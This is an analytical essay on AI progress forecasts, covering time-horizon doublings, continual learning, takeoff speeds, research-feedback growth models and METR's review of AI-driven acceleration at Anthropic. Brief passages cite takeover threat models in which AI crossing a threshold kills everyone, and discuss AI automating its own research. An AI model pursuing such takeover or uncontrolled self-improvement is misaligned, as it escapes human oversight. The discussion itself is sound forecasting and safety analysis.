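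The evidence for it is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material could also plausibly be read in several ways. Time horizons don't clearly show a second acceleration either, since a doubling time of 3.6 months on the new tasks is no faster than one of 89 days on the old tasks. But the estimate surprised even people who already expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive model.

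Twofold changes of pace therefore have some precedent. The gradual recovery to AGI in year 6 is more demanding, because it ends at 7.75 doublings a year, nearly twice the fastest rate in the table, soon after progress had almost stopped. By contrast, the accelerations since 2024 all began when progress was already fast.

### Whether the scale measures the distance to AGI

All of this assumes that AGI arrives when the time horizon reaches some level. But the horizon measures performance on software tasks with checkable answers, and METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In one of METR's new tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI depends on this kind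 of judgment, the horizon could pass 2,000 hours while AGI is still years away.

We can allow for this by adding a gap of g years between the threshold and AGI, so AI must reach the threshold by year T − g. Redwood Research put the median gap between one-month tasks and full automation of research engineering at about two years, with perhaps another three to eighteen months before AI could do all AI research. With a two-year gap, AGI in year 12 needs 1.3 doublings a year instead of one. AGI in year 6 becomes impossible, because AI would have to reach the threshold the moment the slow period ended.

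Researchers could, however, be improving AI's judgment during the years when the measured horizon barely moves. Part of the gap would then close before the later rise, without showing on the chart, and the rise would need less explanation.

Measuring progress on a different scale can also change the conclusion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. In its simple model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 would take uplift minus one 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

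On this scale, if AI made no progress for four years, it could still reach the Automated Coder two years later by improving at 2.1 doublings a year. Kokotajlo puts the present rate at 2.4, so the path that looked demanding in terms of time horizons would not require faster progress than today's.

But the starting point is much less certain than the threshold. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The distance to the threshold is 8.9 doublings from 1.04 and 2.7 from 4.

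### When the threshold is unknown

When progress is measured in time horizons, the threshold is less certain than the starting point. The same update says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. The next table keeps the stylised slow start, with one doubling in four years from a horizon of 4 hours, and varies the distance to the threshold. The last three columns give the number of doublings needed per year after year 4.

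| Distance | Horizon at AGI | AGI in year 6 | AGI in year 9 | AGI in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 doublings | 6 weeks of work | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 9 doublings | 1 year | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 12 doublings | 8 years | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 15 doublings | 65 years | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Each extra doubling needed to reach the AGI threshold adds 1/(T − t) to the required rate, which is half a doubling a year if AGI arrives in year 6 and an eighth if it arrives in year 12. If the threshold is uncertain by three doublings either way, the doubling time required for year 6 ranges from about two months to about five. For year 12, the required rate stays below 1.7 doublings a year unless the threshold exceeds about fifty years of work. A critic therefore can't reject the later date just by arguing that AGI needs a somewhat longer horizon than the forecaster assumed.

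The present horizon is also uncertain, though usually by less. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling. The same analysis has a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Naam's gap between benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI is larger, at about five doublings. Adding five doublings to the nine in the stylised case raises the required rate for year 12 from 1 to 1.6 doublings a year, which is still slightly slower than one doubling every seven months.

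Because the threshold for AGI is unknown, a given speed of progress has only some chance of being enough to reach it by a given year. Suppose the four distances in the table are equally likely, and that progress after year 4 runs at 1.7 doublings a year. AI would then cover 4.4 doublings by year 6, 9.6 by year 9 and 14.7 by year 12. The chance of AGI would be zero by year 6, 50% by year 9 and 75% by year 12. At 3.3 doublings a year, it would be 25% by year 6 and 100% by year 9. A single capability forecast can therefore produce a spread of possible AGI dates, entirely because of uncertainty about the threshold.

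### Whether each doubling is an equal step

A step from 4 hours to 8 counts as one doubling, and so does a step from 1,000 hours to 2,000. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, and its estimate for the next version, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. That increase is only 1.2 doublings, although in hours it is larger than all the progress before it.

Steady exponential growth looks slow and then fast when measured in hours. Suppose the horizon starts at 4 hours and doubles nine times, at even intervals, over twelve years. After four years it has reached 32 hours, which is just over 1% of the total increase, and half of the increase comes in the last sixteen months. Someone who predicts "not much until 2030, then a rush" may have this curve in mind. Its doubling time is constant, so there is no slow start for later progress to make up for.

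Successive doublings may not be equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks in METR's earlier set ran only up to 30 hours, and that the relation between human time and difficulty is not guaranteed to hold for longer tasks. Only about three of the nine stylised doublings, those from 4 hours to about 30, fall within that range.

Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI as their length grew from 2 to 30 minutes, which is nearly four doublings. If there were a similar stretch between 8 and 2,000 hours, AI would cross it with little new ability. Reaching AGI in year 6 would then take about two doublings a year that require substantial new ability, instead of four. A stretch where difficulty rose unusually fast would mean that progress had to be faster, and we don't know which to expect.

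One argument for expecting later doublings to be easier is that people who can carry out a project of several months mostly have the skills for one of several years, so an AI that could do the first might need little more for the second. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, eight doublings take as long as 5.7 would at the initial pace. For AGI to arrive in year 12, the first doubling after the slow period could then take 17 months, and the last would take eight.

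If that pattern continued indefinitely, the horizon would pass every finite length within fourteen years of the restart. A forecast could therefore give a date for AGI even if no finite horizon were long enough to count as AGI. Redwood Research gave a 10% to 15% chance that such an effect would double the average pace before AI reached one-month tasks with 80% success, and reported that Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

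### When a forecast contains several paths

The required later rate describes a single path, whereas a forecast spreads probability over many. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to stagnation, meaning that measured capability rises much more slowly over the next few years than it has recently, and a 40% chance to continued growth. She puts AGI by 2038 at 20% if there is stagnation and 80% if there isn't. Her overall probability is

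0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

She thinks stagnation is the most likely near-term path and that AGI has a nearly even chance of arriving by 2038, but she gives only a 12% chance to stagnation followed by AGI by that date. On her forecast, if AGI arrives by 2038, there is a 73% chance that growth never stalled. A critic who calculates how fast progress must be to get from her most likely near-term path to AGI by 2038 is therefore testing a combination she thinks is improbable.

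In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder has a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. If the threshold were nine doublings away in every case, these dates would imply average rates of about 11, 2.6 and 0.2 doublings a year. Eleven a year is far above the rates on record, so the earliest dates make more sense as cases where the threshold turns out to be fewer than nine doublings away. Because the forecast covers different distances as well as different rates, a single path from today to January 2030 doesn't represent it.

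The mixture reply has limits, which we can calculate. Suppose continued growth were certain to bring AGI by the deadline. Any probability of AGI beyond the chance of continued growth would still have to come from cases with stagnation. So

P(AGI, given stagnation) ≥ (P(AGI) − P(no stagnation)) / P(stagnation).

A forecaster who gives stagnation a 60% chance and AGI a 44% chance must put at least about 7% on AGI arriving by the deadline even if progress stalls, which is easy to accept. If she raises her AGI forecast to 60%, that minimum rises to one in three. A forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 but is 90% sure of stagnation until 2030 must put at least 56% on AGI arriving within the five years after a stall, so she must explain why progress would restart.

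## Missing abilities and late usefulness as reasons for a slow start

A temporary stall could occur because today's AI lacks an ability that most jobs require. Alternatively, AI could improve steadily but become valuable only when it can handle nearly every part of a job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew on both ideas in a widely read December 2025 essay.

### Patel's argument from learning on the job

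In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". The first of the argument's three premises is that people are useful at work because they learn small tasks from experience and a little feedback, so nobody has to build a training pipeline for each one. A biologist told Patel that her work had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and the biologist's next small task would need another training run.

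The second premise is that current training does not teach models to learn on the job. AI companies pay for practice environments in which models rehearse skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He takes the companies' spending as a sign that they don't expect models to learn this way soon. That inference is weak, because a practice environment could pay for itself within a year or two even if learning on the job arrived soon afterwards.

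The third premise is that solving the problem would create enormous value, because copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one AI could in effect learn every job at once. Patel also concludes that AI has had little economic effect so far because the models can't do the work yet, not because firms are slow to adopt them. Firms should find a capable AI worker easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a firm's message history in minutes and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself.

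According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful about overcoming it soon.

### How the predictions have fared

In June 2025, Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave dates for two milestones. The December essay added more dates, which makes this position easier to check than most.

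| Made in | Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 (50%) | Open |
| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 (50%) | Open |
| December 2025 | AI companies release something they call continual learning | 2026 | Partly borne out |
| December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | 5 to 10 more years | Open |
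| December 2025 | AI earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year without automating all knowledge work | 2030 | Ahead of schedule |

"Continual learning" means that a model keeps learning after its release. Research under that name now exists. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method for language models to retain knowledge as they learn. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights, the numbers normally set during training. The researchers gave the model a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. Repairing deliberate damage is much easier than learning a job, because the model worked properly before it was damaged.

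Products are moving in the same direction through faster updates. In September, Patel (2026) interviewed John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work on training models, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports that O'Neill described how the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. But a model that is repeatedly updated for a single firm or task starts to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge. The three researchers expect the gap between updates to shrink from months to days and then hours, at which point they would consider the problem solved.

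The revenue prediction looks too cautious. On 80,000 Hours' figures, the leading companies' revenue would pass $300 billion a year in about eight months at its present growth rate, and in a year even if growth slowed to threefold. The second half of the prediction still holds, since most knowledge work has not been automated.

Patel has since shortened his long-range forecast. In December 2025 he expected AGI, which he defined as the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in "the next decade or two". On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He kept the premise about learning. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most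 famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He now thinks the missing ability will arrive sooner because AI will speed up the research that finds it. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the recent shift to shorter timelines but worries that some people are overreacting.

### Waiting for a discovery

If AI lacks an ability that only a discovery can supply, its usefulness may barely change for years and then jump. We have to judge such a path by the chance that the discovery is made in a given year if it hasn't been made already. The rate of improvement required later is not a useful test, because usefulness doesn't rise gradually.

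That hazard can be constant. Patel's even odds for 2032, made seven years ahead, would correspond to a flat hazard of

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/7) ≈ 9.4% a year.

Every future then contains a jump, but the jumps are spread evenly enough over the years that the average rises smoothly. Someone who reads only the average could mistake it for a forecast of steady progress.

However, a constant yearly chance of the discovery doesn't justify confidence in a slow start. At 9.4% a year, the discovery has an 18% chance of happening within two years and a 33% chance within four. A forecaster who wants no more than a 10% chance by the end of 2030 needs a yearly chance of 2.6% or less, which is too low to make AGI likely in the 2030s. To be confident in a slow start and still expect AGI in the 2030s, she has to explain why the yearly chance will rise. For example, more researchers might take up the problem, or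 the discovery might require several steps that nobody can finish by 2030.

In June 2025, by contrast, Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall steeply after 2030, when companies could no longer quadruple their training computation every year. He therefore thought the yearly chance was highest before 2030, so he could doubt current models and still see a substantial chance of AGI this decade.

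### Waiting for the last tasks

Capability can also rise smoothly while its value comes late, because in some work one failed part can ruin the whole product. Patel mentions this idea from economics, called "O-ring dynamics" after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a job is a chain of 20 tasks, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. The AI's failure rate on each task halves every year.

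| Year | Failure rate per task | Average failures per job | Chance of completing the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.25 | 78% |

A buyer who needs the whole job done correctly at least half the time has no use for the AI until year 4, even though it improves at the same pace throughout. The AI's value can therefore rise late without its progress speeding up.

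The length of the delay depends on how easily people can find and fix the AI's failures. If a person can spot and repair each failed task with little effort, the AI already saves labour in year 1, when it gets 16 of the 20 right. In software, automatic tests catch many mistakes, which may be why Patel treats coding as the main exception to AI's limited economic value. If errors are hard to notice, or if checking the work takes as long as doing it, the AI starts saving labour much later.

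Reliability also varies greatly with task length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the tasks would have to be much shorter, more like hours or days. A firm that can't test results automatically and rerun failed attempts is limited to these shorter tasks.

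Differences between workers could further delay the value AI produces. Patel argues that the best workers produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing AI with the median person overstates what it can contribute. Once models match the best workers, the same comparison would understate their contribution.

The two mechanisms can also combine. Suppose the AI can't do one of the 20 tasks because it depends on having learned a client's preferences. The chance of completing the whole job is then zero, however good the AI becomes at the other 19. If a discovery in year 1 makes the AI as good at that task as at the others, the chance rises to 1%. If the discovery comes in year 5, the chance rises to 78%. The jump is bigger after a longer wait because the AI has kept improving at the other tasks.

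### One breakthrough or many abilities

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) presents a purer version of the missing-ability view. Ruthenis expected language models to become widely used tools that handle problems close to their training data and fail on others. Someone would then find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and by default everyone would die within a year. Ruthenis thought that few insights remained and that finding them might take 5 to 15 years. On this view, progress in current models is weak evidence of when the breakthrough will come.

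Much of what Ruthenis's essay predicted for the near term has turned out wrong. Ruthenis predicted that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours and produced hundreds of other important mathematical results. Ruthenis also thought that models were still about as bad as in 2022 at staying on course through long, complex work, but METR has found models that can finish tasks of about a work week. Ruthenis did write that the essay's other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. Whether it has depends on what counts as mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that AI is starting to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Even so, AI has come close enough to meeting Ruthenis's condition that the essay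 is a poor guide to the next few years.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering the systems that train AI. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to change the nature of the models dramatically.

Ege Erdil, by contrast, expects several abilities to arrive one after another. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked together at Epoch AI, counted roughly one major new ability every three years over the previous decade: playing games, then language, then reasoning and code. Each had taken about a thousandfold increase in training computation. Besiroglu thought the world economy could support only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase, enough for one more ability at the old rate, and he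 named at least three that might still be missing. Erdil expected AI that can do everything a remote worker can around 2045, which would leave time for six or seven more abilities at one every three years.

Erdil also gives a reason why the missing abilities might be the hard ones. In an Epoch AI podcast with Matthew Barnett, Erdil said that raising computer chess from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times more computation. People differ so much at chess because evolution never optimised them for it. They differ much less at handling objects or adapting a plan when circumstances change, which suggests that evolution refined these abilities heavily and that engineers will find them harder to reproduce. Most paid work uses these abilities all the time. Erdil's example of the last-task problem is the travel agent, who spends only a small part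 of the day booking flights.

Erdil has acknowledged erring in the other direction, by expecting slower progress in mathematics and slower revenue growth than occurred. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that his median for full automation was 2040. He also expected that within a year AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store. Besiroglu had said in 2025 that an AI finishing an unfamiliar Steam game would give him substantial reason to change his mind. If Erdil agrees, his 2040 median should already reflect most of that change, since he now expects AI to be able to beat such games.

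### Christiano's case for gradual arrival

The main objection to a quiet start followed by a sudden rise predates these forecasts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would affect the world almost as much. The same applies to the version before it. If Christiano is right, an ability as valuable as learning on the job should have weaker forms that people put to use years earlier.

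Christiano turned this into a testable claim that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now.

If Christiano is right that the economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one, there is a limit to how long growth can stay ordinary. Suppose the first one-year doubling happens in 2036. The four-year doubling must be over by then, so it must start by the beginning of 2032, with growth of perhaps 8%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years. A forecaster who accepts this argument can expect an ordinary economy until 2031, but not until 2035. If she puts the first one-year doubling in 2033, the rise has to begin by 2029. To expect ordinary growth for longer, she would have to expect a more sudden takeoff than Christiano's argument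 allows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden arrival, replied to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that there will be precursors but denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their Flyer. In this picture, economic output keeps growing at about 5% a year until AI crosses a threshold, after which everyone dies within seconds. Before then, other constraints limit AI's effect on output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months.

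Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that companies select for usefulness and evolution did not, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky replies that this shows a difference between the two cases but gives no reason to expect a smooth rise in AI. He thinks evolution shows that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

Events since 2021 support Christiano's view that weaker systems matter. Language models became useful while still missing abilities that every office worker has, and they now bring in about $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky has so far been right that world output would hardly respond. Revenue is a better test for the next few years because it changes before output does. If gradual arrival means that AI earns $10 trillion a year before growth becomes explosive, revenue has to rise a hundredfold, which would take 2.7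 years at the present growth rate, or 4.2 years if revenue tripled each year.

AI can arrive gradually without arriving late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling of output first. This is a smaller change in his view than it seems, because he was already giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

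Even a different kind of AI would take time to pass through the human range, according to a comment on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, Steven Byrnes's essay defending the missing-ability view. Developers would first get it working on huge clusters, and it could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. A jump in the 2030s could therefore take a year or several years.

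In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson measures steepness by AI's capabilities rather than its output, estimating how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, about 50% that it takes less than three years and 80% that it takes less than ten. AI could stall before the 20% mark in any of these cases, so the slow start and the steep finish are partly separate questions.

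### If learning itself arrives gradually

Patel agrees with Christiano about continual learning, the ability that matters most to his case. He compares it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, and researchers are still improving it. Patel expects an early, flawed version of continual learning that rival companies will soon copy and that developers will spend years improving. He also expects diminishing returns from experience. The first thousand AI consultants will learn a great deal, but the millionth is unlikely to see much that the others missed.

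This makes the forecast less steep. In the 20-task example, suppose the other 19 tasks have reached their year-5 reliability and the AI's success rate at the missing task rises evenly from zero to the same level over five years. The chance of completing the job then rises by about 16 percentage points a year instead of jumping by 78. If human-level learning is 5 to 10 years from December 2025 and partial versions exist now, the gain should be visible well before 2030. Patel can still expect an explosive finish, but because learning arrives gradually, that finish has to come mainly from pooling experience across copies or from AI reaching the level of the best workers.

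In a reply to the June essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave another reason to doubt the jump. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 computing operations, and the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, about 3,000 times as many. A method that learned as efficiently as the best people, using similar computation, would therefore produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. Greenblatt infers that AI will probably automate its own research before it learns that efficiently, or that efficient learning will at first require much more computation. He sees the gap between current models and people as one of degree. The models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both.

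### Kokotajlo's reply to Patel

In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo accepted that continual learning might be 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. But if AI automates coding and helps to run experiments after a few years, the 5 to 15 years that remain could shrink to between one and three. In general, if a discovery is L years away at today's pace and research runs a times as fast from year t, it arrives after

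t + (L − t)/a years.

If research becomes five times faster after two years, a discovery that would take 10 years at the current pace arrives in 3.6 years, and one that would take 20 arrives in 5.6. A ten-year disagreement about the difficulty of the problem therefore becomes a two-year disagreement about the date. The timing of the speed-up matters much more, because each year's delay postpones the discovery by almost ten months.

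The formula assumes that AI can help to find an ability it lacks. In December 2025 Patel thought it "super implausible" that systems without a child's capacity to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for decades without success. O'Neill similarly suggested in September that further progress might need a fundamentally new technique that existing AI can't help to invent. Patel has since adopted Kokotajlo's view. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which he says researchers could have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI has proved good at this kind of search in mathematics, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is some evidence that it can do the same in AI research.

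Kokotajlo also suggested that AI may not need to learn as people do. A large group of AI agents could notice which skills customers want, build the practice environments and retrain the model without human help. The model might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but ten thousand copies gathering it together would learn ten times as fast. This answers Patel's complaint that training pipelines for small tasks cost too much. The approach works only for jobs that thousands of copies can practise at once, and Kokotajlo names winning a war as an exception.

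### What each mechanism predicts for 2027 and 2028

If a missing ability is the obstacle, models will keep improving at the skills companies train them for, but an AI placed in a job will be barely better after six months than in its first week, unless its developer releases a new version. Firms could check this by comparing a system's work on the same job over time. Revenue can still rise quickly, but the growth should come mostly from coding and other work that needs little knowledge of a particular firm. The flat hazard above also implies an 18% chance of an early jump by the end of 2028. If learning instead arrives gradually, models should tolerate more and more small updates before they start to forget.

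If the last tasks are the obstacle, the time people spend correcting AI should fall every year, and 90% time horizons should lengthen along with 50% ones. Very few jobs will run without a person until reliability is high, and the first should be those where mistakes are easy to find and fix. A fast rise in the 2030s would look less likely if reliability on individual tasks levelled off, or if models almost never failed at any single task in an occupation but still couldn't do the job. The second result would suggest that the list of tasks leaves out an ability the job needs.

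## AI research done by AI as a reason for later acceleration

Research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, can make progress slow at first and fast later under a single unchanging law. It doesn't require a sudden jump in progress, such as would occur if a missing ability were holding AI back and someone supplied it.

### One law, slow then steep

Suppose AI improves at a rate proportional to its level, so that AI twice as capable improves twice as fast. Let the level A be 1 today and grow at 10% a year, with all growth rates compounded continuously. Then

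dA/dt = 0.1 × A², so A(t) = 1 / (1 − t/10).

The growth rate reaches 20% in year 5 and 100% in year 9, and it increases without bound as year 10 approaches. No real growth rate can do that, so some limit, such as the supply of chips, has to slow growth before then. The law could still describe growth until that limit takes effect.

Now suppose a forecaster sees only the first three years and fits an exponential to them. Its growth rate is a constant 11.9%.

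| Year | Level with feedback | Growth rate with feedback | Level on the fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 33% | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% | 3.2 |

During the three years of data, the two curves never differ by more than 1.6%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. With feedback, the yearly growth rate rises from 10.5% to 11.8% to 13.4%, which the forecaster could detect if she could measure each year's growth to within about a percentage point. She could also plot 1/A, which falls in a straight line towards zero in year 10 with feedback but flattens out under exponential growth.

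Existing data have not settled whether AI's contribution to AI research is accelerating progress. Epoch AI compared different curves on four measures of capability from 2023 onward, and three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest, but several curves that keep steepening also fit well. Even a clearly rising growth rate could come from faster growth in spending on chips and staff. To identify feedback, we also need to know how much of the research AI does, and whether research speeds up when its other inputs grow only as fast as before.

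The choice of growth law matters more than the choice of threshold. With feedback, A reaches 10 in year 9 and 100 less than a year later. On the fitted exponential, it reaches 10 in year 19 and 100 in year 39. Uncertainty about how capable AI must be to count as AGI therefore makes the arrival date very uncertain under steady growth but barely affects it under strong feedback.

However, this kind of feedback cannot explain a slowdown, because the growth rate never drops below its starting value. If something else halted progress for four years from year 5, growth would resume at 20% and diverge in year 14 instead of year 10.

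### Whether feedback compounds or fades

The example leaves out diminishing returns. A common equation from the economics of growth includes them:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the quality of AI software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

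If AI does all the research, and better software raises research effort in proportion, then R grows with A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β).

Feedback compounds if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. Researchers often express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. Feedback compounds when r is above 1. With a starting growth rate of 10%, the outcomes are:

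| λ − β | Growth rate in year 5 | Growth rate in year 9 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | Diverges in year 10 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 18% | Diverges in year 20 |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | Stays at 10% |
| −0.5 | 8% | 7% | Fades towards zero |

The first row, which is the earlier example, is an extreme case because it requires something like λ = 1 and β = 0, so that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. But AI software starts out growing much faster than 10% a year. If its quality is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research, a λ − β of only 0.25 makes the growth rate diverge in 3.6 years, while a value of −0.25 halves it in the same time.

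Feedback is also weak while people still do much of the research. If AI instantly does a fraction f of researchers' work and people do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds more speed than going from 0% to 90%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that feedback has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free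 use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

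METR guesses AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the inference that AI caused the faster pace. Anthropic redacted the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, saying they could help other developers. METR reports no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that analysis is also redacted. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a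 colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past an early warning threshold.

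The scores also fit other explanations. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with the large Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

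The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a stronger objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, so Anthropic's doubling could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier acceleration in the best overall score was 90% and began in April 2024. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it, so a doubled pace alone does not show that AI is improving itself.

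This reading explains the timing of the change well, and METR partly agrees about late 2025. But it does not explain why METR, which has seen the redacted evidence, attributes most of the continuing acceleration to AI. The two accounts also imply different results for 2027. If Anthropic has simply caught up on a training method, its scores should keep rising at the new rate, or rise more slowly as gains from the method run out. If feedback is the main cause and it compounds, the scores should rise even faster than they do now.

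### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

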